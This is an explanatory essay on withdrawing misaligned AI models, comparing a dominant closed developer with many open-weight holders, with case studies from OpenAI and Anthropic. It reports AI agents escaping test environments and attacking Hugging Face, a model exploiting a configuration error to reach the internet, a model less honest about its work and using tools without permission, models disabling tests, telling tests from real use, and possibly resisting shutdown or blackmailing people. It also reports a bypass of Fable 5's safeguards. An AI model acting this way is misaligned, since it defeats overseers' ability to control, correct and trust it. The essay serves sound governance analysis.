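# Withdrawing a misaligned AI model: one dominant developer compared with many holders of the weights

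## What withdrawal means, and the two opposed arguments

Withdrawing an AI model means ending its use after it has gone into service. A developer may retire a model because it is old or expensive to run, but withdrawal matters most when the model turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims or follows habits its developer did not intend. The harm such a model does depends on how many copies are running, how long the fault goes unnoticed, and whether anyone can then stop the copies. Some people conclude from this that a single company should keep control of a powerful model, because it can then switch the model off. Others prefer to spread use across many models and many operators, so that one fault cannot reach everybody at once.

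### Models, weights and copies

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Most current models are neural networks, whose behaviour depends largely on their weights. These are numbers, sometimes hundreds of billions of them, that training adjusts until the outputs are good enough. Anyone who has the file containing the weights can copy it at almost no cost and, with suitable hardware, run the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on advanced AI, distinguishes the model from the system, which is the model together with components such as a chat window or a content filter. A developer can therefore change how a system behaves without changing the weights.

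An instance is one running copy of a model. One file of weights can support as many instances as there is hardware for, and a fault in the weights is present in all of them.

A host is an organisation that runs a model on its own machines for others to use. Hosting a large model is expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the minimum for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at eight specialised processors costing about $25,000 each, not counting the servers around them. It also notes that a small model derived from DeepSeek's R1 can run on a personal computer. Copies of the largest models are therefore more likely than copies of small ones to be in data centres, where somebody can at least find them.

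A model is closed if its weights stay with the developer and its contracted hosts. Everyone else uses it over a network, through an app or an API (an interface through which other software sends the model requests). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API while keeping control of the weights. A model has open weights if the developer publishes them for anyone to download, run and alter. People often call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most developers of these models withhold the training code and data. The difference hardly matters for withdrawal, since the weights alone are enough to keep a copy running.

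People make derivative models from an existing model. They may fine-tune it (train it on additional data), merge it with another model, or compress it to run on cheaper hardware. They may also distil it, which means training a "student" model to imitate its outputs. Distillation requires only the outputs, not the weights, so a closed model can have derivatives that its developer does not control.

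### Misalignment and misuse

Bengio and colleagues define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, and malicious use as intentionally using something to cause harm. If a fraudster gets a model to write a convincing phishing email, that is malicious use of a model that may otherwise be sound. If a programmer asks a model to repair some code and the model disables the tests to make the repair appear to work, the programmer has done nothing wrong and the fault lies in the model. A developer can ban the fraudster, but banning the programmer would leave every other customer with the same faulty model.

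Most of the literature on open weights is about misuse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) covers only two misuse threats, weapons of mass destruction and offensive hacking. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, leaves out loss of control on the ground that no substantial evidence shows open release making it worse than closed release does. It says loss of control will be added if such evidence appears. Much of the usual case against open weights concerns anonymous attackers stripping out safeguards, which has little bearing on a misaligned model in the hands of well-meaning users, although the concern about recall still applies in full.

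### The range of corrections

The fullest list of what a developer can do about a faulty model in service comes from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a paper that borrows from incident response in cybersecurity. They sort the options into five groups, running roughly from mild to severe:

- limits on users, such as blocking particular people or keeping access only for an approved list;
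- limits on frequency, such as a cap on the number of prompts, end users or applications;
- limits on capabilities and features, such as filtering outputs, shortening the text the model can take in at once, ending customers' fine-tuning, or training a dangerous ability out of the model;
- limits on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on the model's access to outside tools;
- shutdown, which covers removing the model from the market, cutting power to the machines that run it, destroying the model and its associated data, and barring its return until an independent review approves.

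Developers can combine these measures, and can set some to trigger automatically where a failure would happen faster than people could decide what to do. Some are more useful than others against a misaligned model. Blocking individual users does little, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that severe harm can arise even when an approved customer uses the model properly. Capping prompts slows the harm but doesn't fix the misalignment. Limiting the model's tools and autonomy reduces what it can reach. Removing the model from the market ends public use, but the weights still exist, so the developer could run it internally or bring it back. Destroying every copy of the weights prevents both.

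Corrections include patches and rollbacks. A patch is a change to the model or the software around it, meant to remove a fault while service continues. A rollback replaces the model in service with an earlier version. Rollback helps only if the earlier version lacks the fault, so O'Brien and colleagues include the option of also pulling previous versions under market removal.

They state that their scheme does not cover open models, for which they consider the restrictions largely unenforceable. Later work finds the same limit. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a developer hosting its own model can, among other things, monitor it, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model, and concludes that the developer loses all of these options for any copy that somebody has downloaded. Zhang also places the limit at the moment the weights become public.

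The everyday word "withdrawal" covers two measures that the EU's AI Act defines separately. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a withdrawal is a measure to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, while a recall is a measure to get the system back, take it out of service or disable its use. Ending the use of a model already in service is therefore closer to a recall. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request either measure from the provider of a general-purpose model. A provider that has published its weights could stop offering them if asked, but it has no technical means of disabling the copies that other people hold.

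### Stopping a model and undoing what it did

Writers on AI policy use "irreversible" in two senses. One concerns a model's availability. When Bengio and colleagues call the release of open weights irreversible, they mean that nobody can recall the copies. Tse and colleagues likewise argue that a developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot close an open one.

The other kind concerns the model's effects. Irreversible harm is harm that remains after every copy of a model has stopped. Suppose a company finds that its AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, is misbehaving, and stops it within the hour. The agent may already have deleted records, paid invoices or sent confidential files to strangers. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) discusses such effects as part of recovering from a bad update. Restoring the earlier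 configuration may be enough if the agent changed nothing else. If it altered its own stored memory, the operator may have to restore a saved snapshot. If it wrote to outside systems, the operator may need compensating transactions, which cancel earlier actions as a refund cancels a payment. Some side effects can't be reversed in any of these ways, and the paper recommends identifying the actions that cause them in advance and putting stricter controls on those actions.

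Whether a model can be stopped is a separate question from whether its damage can be repaired. A developer may be able to stop a closed model completely and still be unable to repair what it did. An open model may do only small, correctable damage for as long as people run it, even though nobody can recall it.

Three quantities describe how well a withdrawal works. Time to discovery, D, is the number of days from the start of use until someone recognises the fault. Time to withdrawal, W, is the number of days from then until the withdrawal takes effect. The residual share, r, is the fraction of instances still running after an attempted withdrawal. If a model enters service on 1 March, its developer recognises the fault on 10 April, and the withdrawal takes effect on 13 April with one instance in fifty still running, then D is 40, W is 3 and r is 0.02. These quantities do not measure irreversible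 harm, which depends on what the instances did while they were running.

### Who makes the models, who holds them, and what people use

"Concentration" is equally ambiguous. It may refer to the number of developers, to who holds a given model's weights, or to the share of all use that goes to one model. These vary independently. For example, a single developer could dominate the market and still publish its weights, or a dozen developers could keep their weights to themselves while nearly all customers choose the same model.

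Tse and colleagues list less dependence on any single point of failure as a benefit of open weights. They also list the accident risk that, when a few open base models underlie a large share of applications, an unresolved flaw in one of them spreads to everything built on it. Both claims can be true, because openness lets more people hold the weights but doesn't necessarily spread use across more models.

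Combining who holds the weights with how far use rests on one model gives four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Instances that one fault reaches | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|
| One dominant closed developer | Most of those in use | The developer, for all of them |
| Several closed developers | One developer's share | That developer, for its share |
| One open model run by many hosts | Most of those in use, plus derivative models that inherit the fault | Each host, for its own copies |
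| Many unrelated open models | A small share | Each host, for its own copies |

When many hosts run the same open model, a fault reaches about as many instances as it would under a dominant closed developer, but nobody can stop them all. The fault is also harder to repair. Tse and colleagues observe that a host of a proprietary model can roll out a fix to everyone, whereas a fix to an open model works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it.

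The table is based on the assumption that separate models have separate faults. But models trained on much the same data, or on each other's outputs, might fail together even if different companies own them. This is called correlated failure, where many instances or models fail at once from a shared cause. "Unrelated" in the last row is therefore a strong condition, and having many different models is not enough to meet it.

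### The argument for concentration

The case for leaving a model with one developer runs as follows.

1. Some faults will come to light only after release. O'Brien and colleagues give several reasons: methods of assessment are immature, some problems arise only when a model meets other systems, and some effects take time to develop. A deceptive model might also recognise a test and behave well until the test is over. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use.
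2. Only a party that controls every copy can stop every copy. A sole holder can do it alone, whereas dispersed holders must each learn of the fault, believe it and act.
3. Stopping the copies limits the harm, because a misaligned model goes on doing damage for as long as it runs.

So a given fault does less damage when one developer holds the weights, because that developer can make both W and r small. This argument assumes that the developer is willing to act and that the weights have not left its control. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights, though they thought security at some companies might be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

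### The argument for diffusion

The opposing case starts from the same misaligned model, at an earlier moment.

1. A dominant developer has more instances running on any given day than it would have if rivals held part of the market.
2. Those instances share their weights and so share the fault. When the circumstances that bring it out occur, they occur for hospitals, banks and software firms using the same model, and the result is correlated failure.
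3. Much of the harm comes before discovery, or is of a kind that stopping the model does not undo. The reasons that O'Brien and colleagues give for faults escaping the tests are also reasons to expect that D may be long.

A dominant developer's model may therefore have done more damage by the time its misalignment is discovered than a less widely used model would do in total, and the power to withdraw it would then come too late to matter much. This argument depends on D and the number of instances, neither of which W or r describes.

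The two arguments also use different comparisons. Supporters of concentration usually compare the dominant closed developer with one popular open model on many hosts, where exposure is similar and recall is harder. Supporters of diffusion need the comparison with several closed developers or many unrelated open models, where each fault reaches fewer instances. Publishing the weights of a dominant model does not by itself produce either of those alternatives. The premises of the two arguments can both be true, since a sole holder may well be the only party able to stop every copy, and most of the harm may still occur before it has any reason to do so. How much of the harm occurs before the fault is discovered, and how much after, is an empirical question, and the answer will differ between a model that slowly gives bad advice and one that deletes a database in a second.

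## How a single developer takes a closed model out of service

Before a developer that alone holds a model's weights can take the model out of service, its staff have to notice the fault and confirm it is real, someone has to decide to act, and engineers then have to close every route by which requests reach the model. O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation covers what the company can settle before anything goes wrong, such as who may order a shutdown and what customers will use instead.

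### Finding the fault and deciding to act

The first sign of a fault may come from automated monitoring, a customer, an outside researcher or a newspaper. In one hypothetical scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, the company learns from investigative journalists what people have been doing with its model. Staff then have to find out whether the incident was isolated or part of a pattern. The developer of a closed model is well placed to search the records for similar cases, because requests pass through its own machines or those of its hosts.

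A developer can check how its model behaved in past use only if it has kept the records, and some customers' terms prevent that. GitHub (2026), which offers Anthropic's Claude models in its Copilot coding assistant, told customers in June 2026 that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs from Claude Fable 5 for up to 30 days. The other Claude models in Copilot ran under "zero data retention". Anthropic wanted the Fable records to catch misuse, but they would be just as useful for checking whether the model had misbehaved. Without such records, the developer has to reproduce the fault by experiment.

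Shutting down a model over a false alarm can do serious harm. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a shutdown can break the applications customers have built on the model, and that in some industries people could die as a result. A developer that is still unsure whether its model is misaligned may therefore prefer a partial measure, such as removing the model's access to tools, while it investigates.

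The time to withdrawal, W, is the time it takes to decide plus the time it takes to carry out the decision. Better engineering shortens only the second part, and commercial pressure can delay the decision almost indefinitely.

### Closing the routes to the model

Customers' software usually names a model in each request. After withdrawing that model, the developer can return an error or pass the request to another model. In a planned retirement, customers have time to switch models themselves. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), for example, announced on 28 May that two preview image models would be retired and advised customers to switch before 17 July, seven weeks later. An emergency allows no such notice, so the developer needs to have chosen a substitute beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues propose moving safety-critical customers first, to less capable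 systems or to human operators.

Large developers also sell their models through cloud companies and have to ask each one to cut off access. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that partners and computing providers adopt the developer's emergency procedures in advance, and that developers take particular care when a partner has access to the weights.

An agent does a job by calling the model many times, and ordinary software carries out the model's instructions between calls. If the developer blocks the model while an agent is working, the job halts at its next call. However, any program the agent has already started on a customer's machine keeps running, and tasks it has scheduled for later still run. The developer could instead let current jobs finish to avoid leaving work half done, but Google Cloud's platform supports agent operations lasting up to seven days, which is a long time to leave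 a misaligned model running.

The developer then has to decide what to do with the weights. It needs them to trace the cause, test a repair and check whether other versions share the fault. O'Brien and colleagues include this kind of root-cause analysis in the recovery stage, and it is much harder once the model has been destroyed. But a thief could steal stored weights, or a manager could restart the model. A reasonable compromise is to keep the weights on machines with no connection to the public service and let only a few people load them. The developer also has to end its own use of the model, since employees can keep using it for their daily work after the public service closes.

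### Where copies can remain

The copies most likely to stay in use after a withdrawal are ones the developer authorised. Some customers run closed models on hardware in their own buildings, often because they handle secret or sensitive data. Google, for instance, offers its AI platform on Google Distributed Cloud, which can run in a customer's own data centre. If such an installation has no outside network connection, the developer cannot switch it off remotely and has to rely on the customer to do so. A contract can require the customer to comply, but someone still has to receive the message and act on it.

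Customers' fine-tuned versions are easier to reach because they normally stay on the host's machines. Google Cloud, for example, serves tuned versions of Gemini 3.5 Flash only from its own endpoints in the United States and the European Union. O'Brien and colleagues list retracting particular fine-tuned versions among the developer's options. However, each version has its own name and users, so a developer that disables only the original may leave hundreds of versions in service.

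Stolen weights are out of reach altogether, as are the weights of a model that has copied itself to outside machines.

Software that still refers to a withdrawn model does no harm if every host has shut the model down, because its requests fail. After Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to look for integrations, aliases and routing rules that still pointed to them. It also warned that a vendor might keep sending requests to a suspended model. The number of such requests does not affect the residual share, r, which depends on how many working copies remain.

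### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, because the updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI had not intended this behaviour, so it was a mild case of misalignment.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company rolled out the update from Thursday 24 April to Friday 25 April. Staff monitored its use over the next two days, and by Sunday they could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, which reduced the problem without changing the weights. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the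 service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Counting from the first day of the release, D was about three days and W about two.

Before release, OpenAI's automated tests gave favourable results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the tests and user trial and released the update. Its release process had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, while tests for faults such as deception served mainly to track progress. A model that passed could therefore be fairly safe against misuse but still misaligned.

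OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the fault. One change added a reward signal, a score that the model is trained to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

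The rollback was fast largely because the fault was easy to notice. Anyone who chatted with the model could see the flattery, and users' reactions reached OpenAI within days. The same monitoring might have taken months to expose a model that wrote subtly insecure code. Two older cases that O'Brien and colleagues mention are limited in the same way, because their faults were also obvious. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues add that neither model had been available long enough for many customers to depend on it. OpenAI's account does not give the number of people who used the faulty update, so it can be used to estimate D and W but not the harm.

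### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, whereas Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted partners working on cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on both products.

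*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the government called at 1 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down. They were still running when the formal directive arrived, which was at 5:21 pm according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred only foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the models. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. A developer that knows little about its users may find it easier to withdraw a model from all of them than from some.

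The hosts did not publish the minute at which the last request succeeded, but several services posted notices. Two websites that track outages, IsDown and Pingoru, preserve three of them. IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) preserves Anthropic's notice. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) preserves the notice from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, and its *Netlify incident* (2026) preserves the one from Netlify, a web company whose "gateway" passes customers' requests on to AI models. GitHub added a dated note to its launch announcement. The table converts the times to Eastern time, assuming IsDown's timestamp is in Universal Time.

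| Service | Earliest notice found | Time since the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own app and API | 8:50 pm, 12 June | About 3 hours 30 minutes |
| Amazon Bedrock (AWS) | 9:26 pm, 12 June | About 4 hours |
| GitHub Copilot | 12 June, no hour given | The same day |
| Netlify's gateway | 4:25 am, 13 June | About 11 hours |
| Microsoft Foundry | None with a time | Unknown |
| Google Cloud | None | Unknown |

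These are the times of the notices, and access may have ended earlier or later. Netlify reported that requests to Fable 5 were already failing, so the eleven hours show when it posted its notice, not how long the model kept running. The only account of Microsoft's response comes from a trade publication. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (2026) reports that Microsoft's services also lost the model, and that running sessions began to fail while new requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Google Cloud's release notes record the launch on 9 June but not the suspension. However, Anthropic later named AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry as the platforms where it had to re-enable access, which suggests that all three had complied.

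In its notice, AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions. Anthropic therefore needed its host to act, and AWS appears to have done so the same evening. A host might be slower if the developer only suspected a fault and had no government order to cite.

Once a developer has cut everybody off, it can readmit approved users gradually. A set of US organisations could return to Mythos 5 first, after the government gave its approval on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Classmethod, a Japanese cloud consultancy, had the model working on Amazon's platform that same day (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

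Anthropic has at least three cloud partners, yet it seems to have stopped public use of a widely available model within an evening, which is encouraging evidence that a developer can withdraw a model quickly. The episode is much weaker evidence of how a developer would handle misalignment. The government made the decision, so Anthropic did not have to discover a hidden fault or decide to act on one. The complaint was also about a bypass of safeguards, with no suggestion that the model was pursuing its own aims.

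The repair would not carry over easily to a misaligned model either. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens exchanges with the main model, and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. This kind of screening works when the dangerous request has a recognisable form. A misaligned model may do damage in response to an ordinary request, so a filter would have to recognise the bad behaviour in the model's output or actions.

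### When other models can do the same thing

During the suspension, Anthropic gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Several less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the one vulnerability. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and officials had not accepted the argument when the company made it before the suspension. Fortune (2026) reported that officials still believed the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities.

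If Anthropic is right, the suspension did little to stop anyone who wanted to use that technique. An attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could use Kimi K2.7, whose weights nobody can recall. Withdrawing a model prevents misuse only to the extent that the model can do harmful things that the remaining models cannot do as well. The suspension might have prevented much more misuse if the bypass had given attackers access to the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

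Misalignment differs from misuse because the users are not seeking the harm. Suppose that coding model A secretly disables tests in 4 of every 100 repair jobs, while model B does so in 1 of every 1,000, though both are equally capable of it. If customers move 10,000 jobs a day from A to B, the number of sabotaged jobs falls from 400 a day to 10. Withdrawing A therefore removes nearly all of the harm to ordinary users, even though it would not stop an attacker who wants tests disabled and can use B instead.

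The existence of equally capable models is an argument against many withdrawals aimed at misuse, but not against withdrawing a misaligned model. Withdrawal is easier when customers have another model to use. Whether it reduces harm depends on how often the replacement misbehaves without being asked to.

### When the earlier version has the same fault

The most common replacement is an earlier version of the same model, which may well have had the same training. According to OpenAI's account of GPT-4o, the company usually takes a base model already trained on a large body of data, trains it on examples of good answers, and then uses reward signals to adjust its behaviour. It released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness this way in about a year. Successive versions can therefore share a base model and many reward signals.

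Rollback worked in April 2025 because the changes that made GPT-4o excessively flattering were new, so OpenAI could return users to an earlier, more balanced version. That version may still have been somewhat sycophantic. OpenAI described the update as "noticeably more sycophantic", and its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

Going back to an earlier version is harder when the previous version has the same fault. For example, a developer might release five versions of a model and introduce a reward signal with version 3 that teaches the model to report success when a task has failed. If customers discover this in version 5, the developer would have to go back to version 2, because version 4 has the same habit. If the habit came from the base model instead, all five versions would have it, and the developer would have no unaffected version to go back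 to.

The developer will not know at first which of these is true. It has to run a new test on each old version, because all of them passed the existing tests. A clean history is only weak reassurance, because customers may have used version 2 for short questions and version 5 for long unsupervised jobs, so version 2 had few chances to misbehave. A model that can tell a test from real use might also pass the new test. Until the developer has an answer, it may have to withdraw the earlier versions too.

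Suppose a developer rolls a model back from version 5 to version 4, and let f be version 4's rate of misbehavior divided by version 5's. If people keep using the model in the same way, the rollback prevents a share 1 − f of the harm that would otherwise continue. If f is 0.8, it prevents only a fifth. The developer could truthfully report that no instance of version 5 was still running, and that r was therefore zero, while four-fifths of the harm continued under version 4.

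When no earlier version is safe, the developer can send customers to a rival's model, hand the work back to people, or suspend the service. A rival's model is the best option if it was trained independently enough to lack the fault. But a rival with a tenth of the market is unlikely to have enough spare hardware to take on the dominant developer's customers overnight.

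## Why a developer able to withdraw a model may keep it running

The case for leaving a model's weights with one developer assumes that the developer will stop the model once it finds a serious fault. The developer might hesitate, partly because its customers have no replacement. Withdrawal also costs it revenue and may drive customers to its rivals, and it has to accept those losses while people still disagree about whether the model is misaligned.

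### Dependence and market share

Customers build a model into their products and working routines, and O'Brien and colleagues expect this dependence to make restrictions difficult in practice. They recommend that developers sign contracts with customers specifying in advance which corrections customers must accept. Such a contract may protect the developer from a lawsuit, but it does not give a hospital or a bank a replacement for the model.

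When a developer withdraws its model, the amount of work its rivals cannot take on grows faster than the developer's market share. Suppose every developer has enough spare hardware to do 10% more work than it does now. If a developer with a tenth of the market withdraws its model, the others can take on nine-tenths of the displaced work. If the developer has 60% of the market, they can take on only a fifteenth. In general, rivals can take on a fraction k(1 − s)/s of the displaced work, where s is the withdrawing developer's market share and k is its rivals' spare capacity as a fraction of their current work. The actual shortfall would be somewhat smaller, because the dominant developer could run an older model on its idle machines or rent them to rivals. But the older model may have the same fault, and renting out a data centre takes time.

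A developer may be tempted to exempt the customers who would suffer most from a withdrawal. In one scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a company limits its model for everyone except approved customers in fields such as energy and the emergency services. If the model is misaligned, such an exemption leaves it running where a failure would do the most harm.

### Revenue and rivals

A developer that withdraws a model without a substitute loses the income from it at once, while most of its costs continue. When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Slower growth than expected could therefore leave it short of cash and more likely to default under its financing agreements.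 A long withdrawal of its main model would cause the same problem more abruptly.

A developer could probably afford a short withdrawal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a detailed review of the filing, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, but also counted $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow for the first half of the year. A company in that position could survive several weeks without one of its products, even if its managers disliked the idea.

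Competition may matter more than the immediate loss. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a company that pulls a model as a precaution may fall behind competitors that care less about safety. Customers who have rewritten their software for another model may not come back. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He put their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months. With gaps that small, even a brief interruption could change which companies are ahead.

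### Acting on ambiguous evidence

Developers rarely get clear proof of misalignment at the start. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI's testers had also sensed a problem before the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 that the company's measurements did not show.

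A developer that weighs the evidence correctly might still wait if the fault is not likely enough to justify the cost of withdrawal. Let p be the probability that the fault is real, H the daily harm withdrawal would prevent if it is, and C the developer's daily cost of withdrawing. Leaving aside customers' losses from the interruption, withdrawal is worthwhile if pH is greater than C. If H is $10 million and C is $2 million, the developer should withdraw the model once p passes 20%.

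But the developer pays for only part of the harm. If it expects lawsuits and lost reputation to cost it a fraction ℓ of H, and it considers only its own finances, it will withdraw the model only when p exceeds C/(ℓH). With ℓ at 0.4, the threshold in this example rises from 20% to 50%. With ℓ at 0.2 or less, the developer would keep the model running even if it were certain of the fault. Stricter liability would raise ℓ. Amodei has argued that AI companies should be liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agreed that liability is vital but thought it insufficient alone, because companies' incentives are not aligned with safety.

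A company can also decide in advance to pause when it is unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes such a rule for its internal training and testing. If the monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. A similar rule for a public service would be far more expensive, since every unresolved alarm would interrupt paying customers.

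The model might also try to influence the decision. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that models could "resist shutdown", and even blackmail people to stay in operation. That is a future risk, but people have already campaigned, without any such pressure, to keep a model running.

### Attachment to GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the models ChatGPT users could choose. Many users protested. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, while others missed its warmth or had come to treat it as a companion. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying subscribers could keep using it. OpenAI restored it for them within days, and Altman promised plenty of notice before any future retirement.

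On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February, 190 days after its first attempt. By then, according to the company, only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. The figure was low partly because OpenAI did not let free users select GPT-4o and had made newer models the default. Even so, 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is probably more than a hundred thousand people.

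OpenAI's retreat shows how quickly users can reverse a decision when the company has no strong reason to resist them. OpenAI removed the model in August to simplify its product, so the retreat does not show that it would have restored a model it considered dangerous. The episode also suggests that moving most people to another model before removing the old one can reduce attachment, but a developer dealing with a serious fault would not have six months to do that.

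People liked GPT-4o for qualities close to the flattery that had been wrong with it. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) recalls a user's report, from the time of the April 2025 update, that ChatGPT had endorsed a decision to stop taking medication. People who like a model because it is agreeable may see the removal of this fault as damage to the product. Users and safety staff would want the same thing done about a model that deletes files, but they may disagree about one that flatters.

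A developer can patch a model instead of withdrawing it, which lets users keep the model but can make it worse in other ways. OpenAI did this in a later case of flattery. On 29 October 2026 it updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. Infobae reports that the new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, and that its score on a set of health questions fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100. OpenAI published no comparison of how much the two versions flatter users.

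### Pauses in training and a model never released

OpenAI also provides the best evidence that a company will accept delays for safety. In July 2026 it disclosed that it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks. OpenAI says that immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. The company said the new security measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used by the work under observation.

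A second pause followed in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its defences. The agents found routes out of the restricted environments and on to the live internet, and the company then closed those routes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems but had not verified the company's repairs.

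In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but that it was less honest than the previous version about what it had done and more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. These are alignment faults, and OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of them.

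OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra while the earlier GPT-6 Astra remained available, so customers kept everything they already had. Nobody had built a business on GPT-6.1 Astra or grown fond of it. OpenAI gave up revenue it hoped to earn, whereas withdrawing a model in service would have cut revenue it was already receiving. Cancelling also required no action by hosts and no emergency plan for hospitals.

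Companies' procedures also make it easier to block a new model than to withdraw one in service. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with "High" capability in areas such as cybersecurity must have sufficient safeguards before the company deploys it. Staff therefore have a set point at which they can refuse, and the model's supporters have to show that it is ready. Once the model is in service, those who want it removed have to reopen the question and make the case against it. A test result that might keep a new model off the market might lead only to a patch for one already in service.

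### Anthropic's policy on pausing

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, in effect from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead.

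This argument is about developing new models, and it is weaker for a misaligned model already in service. If Anthropic stops training, a rival that continues may create the same danger a few months later, whereas withdrawing a misaligned model leaves Anthropic's customers better off as long as the replacement misbehaves less. But Anthropic would lose about as much business in either case, which matters to a company that fears falling behind.

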